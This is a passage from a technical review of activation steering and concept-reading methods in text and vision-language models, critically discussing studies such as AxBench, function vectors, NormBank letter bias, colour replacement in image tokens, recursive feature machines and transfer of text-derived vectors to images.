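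Better steering doesn't answer the objection, since a trained vector might work through a mechanism the model rarely uses. One could call a vector natural if contrastive pairs shift activations along it by a similar amount. If Hewitt's vectors failed this test, his experiments would show what the network can do with an added vector, but not how it normally represents the four tasks. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly, but advises against relying on this without strong tests.

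### When reading and steering come apart

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for reading and for steering on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at each of four layers. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept.

To test reading, they scored each token in new texts and took the highest score. Some texts were near misses, which used a word associated with the concept in a different sense. To test steering, they gave the models ordinary instructions, and another language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. A fluent reply full of references to the Golden Gate Bridge scores zero if it ignores the instruction.

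The difference of means was among the best methods for reading concepts. For steering, prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and the difference of means did worse than both. This doesn't contradict Im and Li, who compared only ways of extracting a vector.

The gap doesn't prove that the models use different directions for reading and steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues averaged activations over texts that already contained the concept, which suits detecting it in similar texts. Ye and colleagues later found that activations recorded just before a behaviour usually steer better. With a prompt, a user can also ask for both the concept and a relevant answer, while a fixed vector pushes towards the concept regardless of the instruction.

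Training one vector for both detection and steering narrowed the gap. In ReFT-r1, a method from Wu, Arora and colleagues, the dot product of the vector w with each activation gives a detection score, with negative scores set to zero. During training, the method adds w at every token, multiplied by the average of the k highest scores in the text. Training makes replies that contain the concept more probable and keeps the scores outside the top k small. ReFT-r1 was competitive at detection and was the only vector method that came close to prompting and fine-tuning at steering, so one direction can serve both purposes fairly well. Hewitt, citing later work from 2025 and his own comparison, reports that trained vectors steer better than the difference of means and with fewer side effects. The weak results in AxBench therefore don't show that adding a vector is inherently a poor way to steer.

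In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors match the dictionary directions found by sparse autoencoders. Many of these directions have labels, so a steering vector for a concept should contain the direction with the matching label. The test covered 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The matching direction was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. However, the test assumes that the autoencoder found the concept and that its label is right. In AxBench, sparse autoencoders were worse than the difference of means at both reading and steering, so the mismatch may be due to the dictionary.

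### When the answer can't be decoded

Steering can also work when the answer isn't visible in the unsteered activations. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving a word's antonym. To build each one, Nadaf subtracted the average activation on 15 prompts without examples from the average on 15 prompts with correct examples of the task. The study covers 12 tasks and six models.

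Nadaf used the logit lens to test whether the unsteered model already encoded the answer. This method applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to activations from earlier layers. Nadaf counted decoding as successful if, at some layer, the correct token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of the questions, and steering as successful if its accuracy was above 10%.

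In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering succeeded and decoding failed. The reverse happened in three. Both tests gave the same result in the other 59, although the abstract calls steering without decoding "universal".

The ten cases make sense if the vector represents the task rather than the answer. Given "hot", for example, the vector could encode the instruction to give an antonym, and later layers could then find "cold". In support of this, function vectors worked best at layers 2–8, while answers became readable only around layers 28–32. When Nadaf applied the output matrix to the function vectors, the highest-scoring tokens formed incoherent sets, even for vectors with more than 90% steering accuracy.

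Part of the failure also comes from the logit lens, because a small non-linear classifier could read the answer in five of the ten cases. None of Nadaf's methods could read it in the other five, but Nadaf used them to look for the answer, not the task, so the results don't rule out a readable direction for the task itself. They do show that listing the words a vector favours isn't enough to identify what it represents.

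### Does the vector change a judgement or a letter?

In multiple-choice tests, a vector can raise the score of the correct option without changing how the model assesses the question. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* using NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. When they built their vectors, A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. A vector from taboo to expected might make the model more likely to classify behaviour as expected, or it might only make the model more likely to output the letter C.

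The researchers kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters stood for. The table shows how much steering raised the target's log-probability relative to the source's, for the original letters and for the labels. For the vector from taboo to expected, the original target letter is C and the source letter is A. The numbers are averages over four models and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

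| Meaning of A, B, C | Change for the original letters | Change for the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, the vectors appear to work very well. But under every new assignment, they pushed the model more toward the original letter than toward the intended label, and in two cases they pushed it slightly away from the intended label.

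Gao and colleagues then replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and changed the order of the rows. Vectors that had steered the model towards C now tended to steer it towards Z or 3, even when that option was no longer in the third row. The vectors seem to have encoded something like the third identifier in a sequence, not just the letter C or a position on the page.

A small part of each vector caused most of this effect. The researchers found the few directions that most strongly affected the choice between letters, and split each vector into a part along these directions and a remainder. The part along these directions had 15.4% of the squared length but produced 96.3% of the effect.

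Other steering vectors may not mainly encode answer letters. When the researchers built these vectors, each letter always stood for the same label, so the letter varied with the concept. Assigning letters at random, as Bhattarai and Alhanai did, should largely remove this confound. The effect also appeared mainly in later layers, and the main experiment steered about three quarters of the way through each model. On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, the vectors followed the labels more than the letters. But the researchers steered at middle layers there, so the layer may explain the difference rather than the dataset.

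### Controls for the stronger claim

One control that would strengthen the claim that an honesty vector represents honesty is to add random vectors of the same length at the same layer. This shows how much of the honesty vector's effect comes from disturbing the activations at all. Gao and colleagues subtracted the effect of random vectors, but their vectors still followed the letters, so passing this test doesn't establish which concept a vector affects.

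**Perpendicular vectors** can show whether the effect is specific to one direction. They should be as long as the steering vector, and researchers should compare their effects with those of the steering vector and of no steering. Researchers can also split the steering vector, as Gao and colleagues did. If removing the part that affects answer letters leaves the model just as honest, a preference for letters can't explain the result.

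Tests on **new formats** show whether the effect depends on the wording or layout used to build the vector. Nadaf extracted function vectors from prompts such as "The opposite of hot is" and tested them on differently worded ones such as "antonym(hot) =". In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points on the strongest tasks, but by 17.6 points on English-to-Spanish translation. An honesty vector should likewise work when the answer letters are reassigned, the wording changes or the questions list no answers.

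Open-ended outputs matter because a model can choose the honest option in a multiple-choice test and still give a dishonest answer in its own words. Gao and colleagues also tested vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy on 918 free-form replies from Llama 2. Three language models graded the replies, and people checked a sample of 180. Multiple-choice scores and free-form replies sometimes led to different conclusions. Similarly, the directions that Kocielnik and colleagues found for questionnaire answers were largely separate from those for gambling choices. A vector that makes a model describe itself as honest might therefore not stop it from lying.

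Finally, **side effects** show what else the vector changes. The Alignment Forum post *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that steering often reduces performance substantially, and that many studies underestimate the loss or don't measure it. It recommends testing steered models on small versions of standard benchmarks and measuring perplexity on high-quality text. Tests of an honesty vector should also cover related traits, such as caution and willingness to refuse, at several steering strengths. If refusals rise as quickly as honest answers, the vector may mainly represent caution.

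These tests still can't distinguish between vectors that have the same effect on every output. To tell such vectors apart, researchers have to compare them with the activation shifts that honest and dishonest texts produce without steering. The evidence that a vector matches a representation the model uses is strongest when those shifts point along the vector and removing them makes the model's behaviour less sensitive to the difference between the texts.

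## Reading and steering concepts in multimodal models

In a contrastive pair for a vision-language model, researchers can vary the picture, the instruction or the answer, whereas in a pair for a text-only model they can vary only the text. Vectors made by varying the picture may represent something different from vectors made by varying the instruction or the answer, even if they share a name.

Tian and colleagues gave Idefics2-8B pairs of prompts with the same photograph and answer text but different instructions. One told the model to pretend to be an honest person talking about the image, and the other a dishonest one. They recorded activations after each token of the answer and used the first principal component of the differences within pairs as the concept direction. They describe taking every difference in the same order, so centring the data would again remove the shift that all pairs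 share. They then scored the answers that the model wrote in each role, token by token.

The evidence consists of example heatmaps. In the honest role, the model described a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge accurately, and its tokens scored high. In the dishonest role, it exaggerated the bridge's length and got the bridge's material wrong, and the scores dropped around those words. For fairness, the model described a man and a woman working together. The unfair description portrayed the man as dominant and the woman as passive, and it scored lower. Tian and colleagues also read fearlessness from descriptions of the ocean and power from descriptions of the US Capitol. Power appeared mainly in the upper layers, while fearlessness also produced changes in lower ones.

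These examples suggest that an instruction to play a role can be detected in a vision-language model's activations, as it can in a text-only model's. They provide little evidence about how the model handles images, because both halves of each pair contain the same photograph. Much of the photograph's contribution therefore cancels, and the direction could come entirely from the language model. The model could also have learned the bridge's length and material from text. The word "dishonest" stays in the prompt while the model writes, so a low score may reflect the instruction rather than an error in the sentence.

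Tian and colleagues don't report how often the scores separate honest from dishonest answers, or how a random direction would score. To find a direction for power, they contrasted a humble, moral person with a power-seeking, immoral one, so the direction mixes power with morality. They also claim that these representations can overcome hallucinations, but they didn't steer the model.

A balanced set of inputs could test whether an honesty direction depends on the picture. For example, a photograph of a red car and a copy in which the car is blue could each be paired with the captions "The car is red" and "The car is blue". Researchers could then subtract the average activation for the two mismatched pairs from the average for the two matching pairs. Each photograph and each caption appears once in each average, so their separate contributions cancel, and the remaining difference depends on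 whether the caption fits the picture.

### Contrasts in the image and in the answer

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, varied the image. They generated pictures of coloured shapes and recorded the image tokens as they entered the language model. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, compared activations for different answers, such as "yes" and "no". The studies also differ in where they recorded and steered:

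| Study | What differs | Where they recorded | Where they steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Instruction | Answer tokens, at many layers | No steering |
| Savietto and colleagues | Image | Image tokens, before the language model's layers | All image tokens, at the same point |
| Khayatan and colleagues | Answer | Answer activations, usually at the last layer | The same layer |

Changing the picture is the most direct way to find a vector for a visual concept, though replacing an object can also change the brightness or layout. Sorting examples by the model's answers is easier because the answers supply the labels. But the resulting vector may represent the word the model is about to write rather than anything in the picture, much as the NormBank vectors followed answer letters.

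Khayatan and colleagues also built a vector that strengthens refusals. They compared harmful requests in text alone, which models refuse more often, with the same content presented as text and an image. Steering Qwen2-VL with this vector cut the harmful requests it complied with from 45 to 5 out of 100, and they report that the model remained useful on safe tasks. But only one group of requests includes images, so part of the vector may represent the absence of an image rather than a reason to refuse.

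Other kinds of input involve the same choices. For speech, a pair could be the same sentence spoken calmly and angrily, although loudness and speed would tend to vary with the emotion. For a vision-language-action model, which outputs movements for a robot, the pair could be instructions to move slowly and to move fast. One could then measure the effect directly from the robot's speed, without a language model to judge it.

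### Extracting and replacing visual concepts

Savietto and colleagues studied the open models Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each generated picture became 256 image tokens. To get a vector for red, they drew a single red shape in many positions and averaged the activations of the relevant tokens. They then subtracted the average over all concepts and scaled the result to length 1. This is a difference of means, with the overall average as the negative group.

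They compared these averages with linear probes. Each probe learns one direction and scores every image token along it. Tokens with higher scores get more weight in an average, and the probe uses this average to predict whether the scene contains the concept.

A third method uses principal component analysis to clean up the probes' directions. Six colours and six shapes give 36 combinations. If colour and shape contribute independently, the 36 vectors can vary along only ten dimensions, five for colour and five for shape, because six points span at most five dimensions around their average. The method therefore keeps the first ten principal components and discards the rest.

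To replace concept A with concept B, Savietto and colleagues changed every image token as follows:

h ← h + (hᵀv_A)(v_B − v_A)

Suppose red is (1, 0) and blue is (0, 1). Replacing red with blue moves a token on a red rose from (3, 0.5) to (0, 3.5) and leaves a token on a leaf unchanged at (0, 0.5). The strength of the change depends on how much red the token already contains, so there is no α to choose. The change has the same form as the simple weight edit uwᵀ, with u = v_B − v_A and w = v_A.

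The replacement is incomplete when the two vectors overlap. If blue were (0.5, 0.87), with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to red, a token at (3, 0) would move to (1.5, 2.6) and keep half of its red component.

In one test, Savietto and colleagues used 60 real photographs, ten for each of six colours, and replaced each object's colour with each of the other five. A trial succeeded if the model then named the new colour. In another, they replaced one object in a generated scene with a different one, such as a red square with a blue triangle. Here the model had to report the blue triangle, stop reporting the red square and still report a third object correctly. The table gives the success rates in percent:

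| Test | Method | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours in photographs | Probe | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 |
| Colours in photographs | Probe, cleaned up | 32.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 |
| Colours in photographs | Averages | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 |
| Objects in generated scenes | Probe | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Objects in generated scenes | Probe, cleaned up | 44.2 | 46.8 | 17.9 |
| Objects in generated scenes | Averages | 78.1 | 35.9 | 75.3 |

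This is much stronger evidence than the heatmaps. The vectors came from flat shapes in a single shade of each colour, yet they worked on photographs with natural lighting. The researchers changed only image tokens, and in one example Qwen described a red rose as blue in otherwise normal prose. The second test also required the red square to disappear from the answer, so a vector that just made the model mention blue triangles would have failed.

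The comparison between the probes and the averages is less clear. The colour probes were trained on scenes with several shapes, whereas the averages came from pictures with only one. The replacement rule also moves an activation only as far as its component along v_A. If a token has a component of 3 along the averaged vector but only 0.3 along the probe's direction, the probe's edit is a tenth as large. Savietto and colleagues conclude that the probes found shortcuts, directions that separate the training images but aren't the ones the model uses. But the probes may have failed because the edits were too small, and testing them at higher strengths would show which explanation is right.

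### Whether similar vectors predict mistakes

Vision-language models often make mistakes in crowded scenes, such as reporting a red circle when the picture contains a red square and a green circle. This is an example of the binding problem, psychologists' term for the difficulty of tracking which features belong together. Savietto and colleagues suspected that models confuse objects whose vectors overlap.

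They found that two of the 36 vectors were more similar if the objects had the same colour or shape, and that it made little difference which colour or shape it was. This is what we would expect if the vector for "red square" were roughly the sum of a vector for red and one for square. Such a code lets the model represent combinations it has rarely seen, but it can also lose information:

(red + square) + (green + circle) = (red + circle) + (green + square)

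The model can tell the two scenes apart as long as the objects occupy separate image tokens. If a later layer averages those tokens, the model can't recover from the average which colour went with which shape.

To test whether overlap predicts errors, they generated pictures with 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asked whether each contained a target, such as a purple heart. They found the other shape in each picture whose vector was most similar to the target's, grouped the pictures by this similarity and calculated each group's accuracy. As similarity rose, the models more often missed targets that were present and reported targets that were absent. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present. When it was absent, the correlation was −0.83 for Qwen, −0.88 for InternVL and −0.69 for Gemma. The paper's conclusion gives correlations above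 0.83 in size, which doesn't fit Gemma's −0.69.

These correlations overstate how well similarity predicts a single answer, because averaging within groups removes most of the variation between pictures. The number of shapes could also explain part of the pattern. Ten of the 35 other combinations share the target's colour or shape. If the other shapes are chosen at random, a single one shares a feature with the target 29% of the time, and at least one out of ten does 97% of the time. Crowded pictures therefore tend to have higher maximum similarity, and they may be harder for other reasons. Ruling this out would require comparing pictures with the same number of shapes. Even then, counting shared features might predict errors as well as the vectors do.

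Savietto and colleagues extracted vectors for 100 hues spaced evenly around a standard colour wheel. The vectors formed a loop, with the greens crowded together. Vectors became less similar as their hues grew further apart, up to about a quarter of the wheel, but similarity rose again slightly for some distant hues. The pattern was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between their tables of similarities. As with the weekdays, no single vector represents "one step around the wheel", because the vectors form a loop. The replacement rule avoids this problem because it specifies both the starting colour and the target.

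They then showed the models between 4 and 12 lettered squares and asked which was closest in colour to another square. They measured a model's confidence as the logit of its chosen letter minus the average logit of the others. They also calculated how much the chosen colour stood out from the alternatives, using either the vectors or distance on the colour wheel:

| | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
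| Correlation with confidence, vectors | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with confidence, colour wheel | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Choices predicted correctly, vectors | 74.6% | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| Choices predicted correctly, colour wheel | 72.3% | 71.6% | 67.1% |

The vectors predicted confidence clearly better than the colour wheel did, but predicted the choice itself about equally well. The colour wheel is a weak baseline, though, because equal steps around it don't look equally large to people, and many of its greens look alike. A scale based on human colour perception might reduce the vectors' advantage. It could also show whether the greens cluster together because they share a name, as Savietto and colleagues suggest, or because they look similar.

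Both experiments are correlational. Showing that overlap causes the errors would require making the vectors of two objects less similar and checking whether the model then confuses them less often. Savietto and colleagues studied only the image tokens entering the language model, so some errors may also arise in its later layers.

### Recursive feature machines

Averages and linear probes work best when a concept shifts activations in a consistent direction. A recursive feature machine can also find a direction when the relationship between the concept and the activations is non-linear. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) used this method to read and steer concepts in language models. A later version, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (*Science*, February 2026), extends the approach to reasoning and vision-language models.

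The procedure runs separately at each layer:

1. **Collect examples.** Run the model on prompts with and without the concept, and record the activation of the last token. Label the examples 1 and 0. As few as 64 prompts can be enough.
2. **Fit a predictor.** Predict the label of a new activation from its similarity to each training activation. The similarity is exp(−distance/L), where L sets how quickly it falls with distance. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, with weights that reproduce the training labels.
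3. **Find what the prediction depends on.** At each training activation, compute the gradient ∇f, which shows how the prediction f changes with each entry. Then average the products of these gradients with themselves: M = (1/n) Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ.
4. **Change the distance.** Replace the ordinary distance between x and z with √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)). Differences along directions that affect the prediction now count for more. Return to step 2 and repeat.
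5. **Extract the direction.** After a few rounds, take the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue.

M has one row and one column for each entry of an activation, so its eigenvector is a direction in activation space and can represent a concept, unlike the principal eigenvector of an attention matrix.

For example, suppose the first entry of an activation is 2 or −2 when a concept is present and 1 or −1 when it is absent, while the second entry is irrelevant. The difference of means is zero. A predictor that has learned f = x₁² has gradients of 4, −4, 2 and −2 along the first entry. These also average to zero, but their squares average 10. M therefore has a 10 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and its leading eigenvector is (1, 0). In the next round, the predictor treats two activations that differ only in the second entry as identical.

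The direction is useful for reading the concept, but adding a fixed vector along it can't steer consistently. Adding (1, 0) moves a first coordinate of 2 to 3, which keeps the concept, but moves −2 to −1, which removes it. A non-linear method can therefore find where a concept is encoded even when adding a fixed vector isn't the right way to change it.

Beaglehole and colleagues read a concept by projecting each layer's activation onto one or more directions for that layer, then training a final classifier on the scores from all layers. They steer by adding the directions at every layer and every token, choosing the strength α separately for each model and concept. Vectors added at earlier layers stay in the residual stream, so this differs from the usual single-layer intervention even when α is the same.

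They tested reading on hallucination benchmarks for text. HaluEval and FAVA test whether a classifier can detect false content, while HaluEval-Wild sorts user questions into six types that tend to cause it. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B. In the second column, the directions came from question answering and the test used more general text:

| Method | HaluEval | HaluEval, general | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
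|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machines, all layers | 93.8 | 83.7 | 68.4 | 64.5 |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 93.5 | 81.8 | 61.4 | 66.7 |
| Recursive feature machine, best layer | 91.6 | 82.0 | 63.9 | 70.2 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8 | 71.0 | 57.8 | 67.9 |
| Zou and colleagues' method | 77.3 | 80.1 | 54.5 | not applicable |

When both used all layers, recursive feature machines beat logistic regression by only 0.3 points on HaluEval. Their advantage was larger on general text and on FAVA, but logistic regression did slightly better on HaluEval-Wild. The FAVA and HaluEval-Wild results are noisy, with uncertainties of roughly 3 to 9 points. Combining layers explains much of the improvement, and the non-linear predictor helps only on some tasks. GPT-4o, now an old model, reached 65.2% on HaluEval by judging the texts without access to Llama's activations.

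UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) summarises the *Science* paper. In models such as Llama and DeepSeek, the researchers identified and influenced 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and locations. Finding and applying a direction took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Newer and larger language models were easier to steer. The method looks practical for many concepts, but detecting false statements in text doesn't test whether a model can tell what is in a photograph.

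### What fine-tuning does to concepts

Khayatan and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning moves a multimodal model's concepts by constant vectors. If so, one could add those vectors to the original model instead of fine-tuning it. They fine-tuned LLaVA, which combines a vision encoder with a 7-billion-parameter language model, to emphasise places, colours or sentiments.

For a word such as "bus", the researchers collected activations for images whose captions contained it. They sorted the activations into 20 clusters with K-means, which assigns each activation to the nearest cluster average, and treated each average as a concept. To describe a concept, they multiplied it by the output matrix and listed the words with the highest logits. The list for one bus concept might include "street" and "city", and the list for another might include "red" and "yellow".

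They then subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's for every image in a cluster. They added the average difference to the original concept and compared this shifted concept with a matching concept in the fine-tuned model. In most cases, the shifted concept shared more top words with the fine-tuned concept than the original concept did.

This is less surprising than it looks. Suppose that a cluster contains two images with original activations (1, 0) and (3, 0), and that fine-tuning moves them to (1, 4) and (3, 2). The original concept is their average, (2, 0), and the average shift is (0, 3). Adding the two gives (2, 3), which is exactly the average of the fine-tuned activations. This happens for any set of shifts, however irregular, because

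average of old activations + average change = average of new activations

The test therefore shows whether the fine-tuned model still groups roughly the same images together. It doesn't show that adding the vector to the original model would make it write the fine-tuned model's captions.

Khayatan and colleagues also found that concepts were recovered better when the individual shifts agreed in direction, with a correlation of 0.65 for the colour fine-tuning. Agreement between individual differences had predicted steering success in text models too. Here, though, irregular shifts may simply scatter a cluster's images among several new clusters, so the original cluster's average no longer matches any one of them.

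### Object hallucination and input-dependent steering

Object hallucination is when a vision-language model reports an object that isn't in the picture, as in the visual search experiment. Researchers often test for it with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a photograph contains a dog. A fixed vector can reduce false "yes" answers just by making the model say "no" more often.

Khayatan and colleagues showed how large this effect can be when they built a vector from "yes" to "no" and added it at LLaVA's last layer while the model answered questions about images. The number of "no" answers rose by 828, and accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 90.8% to 69.0%, while accuracy on other questions fell by only about two points. The researchers wanted to change the answers, so the drop doesn't mean their method failed. However, a vector meant to prevent hallucination could have the same effect.

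Suppose a test has 50 photographs with a dog and 50 without. An unsteered model answers "yes" to 48 of the first group and 15 of the second, for an accuracy of 83%. Steering the model towards "no" with a vector lowers these numbers to 40 and 5. Accuracy rises to 85% and false detections fall by two thirds, but the model misses ten real dogs instead of two, which the hallucination rate alone would not show.

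A fixed vector added at the last layer pushes towards "no" whatever the photograph shows, so it can't make the model more cautious only when caution is needed. The effect of a vector added earlier can depend on the photograph, because later layers can still combine the vector with information from the image tokens.

Fixed vectors can also change answers they weren't meant to change. When Khayatan and colleagues steered from "white" to "black", the number of "white" answers fell by 98, but the number of "black" answers rose by 441, so at least 343 of the new "black" answers replaced answers other than "white". Accuracy on questions whose answers weren't numbers or yes/no fell from 71.1% to 58.4%.

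Fixed vectors steered image captions towards particular styles. Steering towards places raised the number of captions about places from 430 to 796, and steering towards colours raised the number about colours from 1,309 to 2,561. Steering towards sentiments had a much smaller absolute effect, raising the number of captions expressing them from 2 to 48.

One way to make steering depend on the input is to choose a different vector for each kind of activation. Khayatan and colleagues compared the two approaches for replacing gendered words in captions, such as "boy", with neutral ones, such as "child". The fixed vector was the difference between the averages for neutral and gendered captions. For the input-dependent version, they grouped activations into concepts and steered each gendered concept towards the most similar neutral one. The table gives the share of gendered words that became neutral:

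| Model | Gendered words | Fixed vector | Concept-specific vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 794 | 29% | 80% |
| Idefics2 | 815 | 29% | 39% |
| Qwen2-VL | 926 | 14% | 32% |

The concept-specific vectors did better in all three models, but they may also have been longer. Khayatan and colleagues used α = 1 for both methods and didn't scale the vectors to the same length, so a stronger fixed vector might have reduced the difference. The counts also don't show whether the captions remained accurate in other respects.

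Applied to hallucination, this approach would steer a false mention of a dog differently from a false mention of a chair. But it would still need a signal that the object is missing from the image, because correct and incorrect mentions of a dog may fall into the same cluster. The balanced comparison of matching and mismatched captions could provide that signal if the model encodes the mismatch in a consistent direction.

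*SteerVLM* (Sivakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a small module to adjust the activations that connect the text with the image. The module learns from paired prompts for a behaviour and its opposite, and its adjustments vary with the input while the model's weights stay the same. The paper reports that this gives fine-grained control and preserves performance on unrelated tasks. Unlike a fixed vector, the module can learn when to intervene. But its success is weaker evidence than a fixed vector's would be that the model encodes the behaviour as a direction, because the module may perform computation that, with a fixed vector, the model would have to do itself.

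## Whether directions found in text carry over to images

Writing two sentences that differ in one concept is much easier than finding two photographs that do. If directions found in text also worked on images, researchers could build a vector from sentences and use it to read or change what a vision-language model reports about a picture.

### Why transfer might be expected

Most vision-language models are built on a trained language model, whose weights developers sometimes keep fixed while training on images paired with text. In that case, its layers respond to any activation exactly as before, and training can reduce the loss only by changing the image tokens that the projector outputs. A photograph of a dog produces the caption "a dog" only if these layers turn its tokens into the word "dog". The easiest way for the projector to produce such tokens may be to use a direction that already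 leads the language model to output "dog".

The argument from log-odds gives another reason to expect directions to carry over, since it doesn't require the context to be text. Suppose replacing a photograph of a king with one of a queen changes the log-odds of every word as much as replacing "He" with "She" does. Then both replacements shift the final activation before the answer by the same vector.

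However, this argument covers only the last layer, and only at tokens from which the model predicts a word. Most vision-language models don't predict words from their image tokens, so the projector could use quite different directions there, as long as attention passes the right information to the answer tokens.

Whether a vector v found in text still works after a model is trained on images depends on how it is used. It can still steer text tokens if the later layers respond to it as they did before that training. For v to steer image tokens, those layers must also respond to it in the same way at image positions. Using v to detect the concept in images requires that images containing the concept shift activations along v, and a threshold set on text works for images only if images and texts also have comparable scores.

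### Steering visual answers with vectors from text

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested transfer directly in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They extracted vectors from the text-only models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and added them to three vision-language models built on these: PaliGemma 2 (3 and 10 billion parameters) and Idefics3 (8 billion).

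They made one vector for each of four topics, including spatial relations and counting. For each topic they collected sentences in which a particular word expresses it, then took the average activation at those words and subtracted the average at the other words. The spatial vector therefore separates words about position from other words, rather than "left" from "right", so adding it might make spatial information more prominent without favouring a particular answer.

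The researchers chose the layer and strength on 500 to 600 questions per task from CV-Bench, a test of visual perception, and used 150 others for testing. For comparison, they had GPT-4o write 30 instructions meant to improve the model's visual reasoning and kept the one that worked best on the training questions. The table gives accuracy in percent for the difference of means:

| Task | Model | Unsteered | Text tokens steered | Image tokens steered | Both steered | Best prompt |
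|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | PaliGemma 2 3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 74.0 |
| Spatial relations | PaliGemma 2 10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| Spatial relations | Idefics3 8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 |
| Counting | PaliGemma 2 3B | 59.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| Counting | PaliGemma 2 10B | 63.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Counting | Idefics3 8B | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |

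The vectors improved answers about spatial relations, while the best prompt made those answers worse in two of the three models. For counting, the largest gain was 2.7 points, or four questions.

Most of the spatial improvement came from steering text tokens. (Gan and colleagues attribute the smallest model's 83.3% to steering both kinds of token, but their table gives that figure for text tokens alone.) Steering only the image tokens changed the number of correct answers by +4, −1 and +5 out of 150. At this sample size, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 3 points, so these changes could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that the layers still respond usefully to v after training on images, but weak evidence that v works at image tokens.

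Gan and colleagues then kept the layer and strength fixed and tried five other datasets, using a few dozen examples from each to decide which tokens to steer. Over the 15 combinations of model and dataset, steering with the difference of means raised accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.0 for prompting. The average gain falls to 5.7 points without one result, Idefics3's rise from 59.8% to 94.0% on CLEVR, which here tested counting in computer-generated scenes. A constant vector can't contain the number of objects in each scene, so Idefics3 must already have had most of that information, and steering made its answers reflect it.

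The effect may also not be specific to the topic, since the vector for attributes, such as colour, also improved answers about spatial relations. Gan and colleagues suggest that recognising attributes helps a model find the objects in the question. But a vector could also raise accuracy by correcting a bias towards certain answers, as the push towards "no" did in the hallucination example. Testing random vectors and reporting accuracy separately for questions with different correct answers would help distinguish these explanations.

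### Different vectors, similar effects

Emotions allow a stricter test, because each vector should favour a particular answer. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) made vectors for six emotions in three 8-billion-parameter models, using stories, photographs of faces or generated pictures. For each emotion, they took the average activation, subtracted the average over all six, and removed the directions along which activations for neutral inputs vary most. They then showed the models new photographs of faces and added a vector at every image token, scaled to half the length of a typical activation.

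In Qwen3-VL, the image-derived vectors raised the log-probability of the intended emotion by 4.96 and lowered those of the other five emotions by 1.43 on average. Text-derived emotion vectors had similar effects at image tokens, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Steering changed the emotion the model named for 47% of the photographs, but changed the gender it named for only 2%.

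Yet the text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31. As with the dissimilar vectors in text models, the two may share a component that the later layers use. For sadness, for example, the rest of the text vector might reflect typical plots of sad stories, and the rest of the image vector might reflect what sad faces look like.

*Through the LENS* (2026), a study of the geometry of vision-language models, found similar transfer in LLaVA. It reports that moving image tokens at layer 8 towards the centre of a cluster of mostly text activations worked about as well as moving them towards a cluster of mostly image activations.

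Transfer also works in models that generate pictures. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which generate text and image tokens one at a time with the same weights. For eight concepts, they made text vectors from 100 pairs of sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and image vectors from 100 pairs of edited pictures. They added each vector while the model generated text or a picture, and a language model judged whether the steered or unsteered output showed more of the concept.

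In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors had on average 84% as much effect on pictures as image vectors did, and image vectors had 74% as much effect on text as text vectors did. In the other two models, text vectors steered pictures better than image vectors did, mainly because the image vectors were weak. A vector for formal language also made the people in generated pictures dress more formally.

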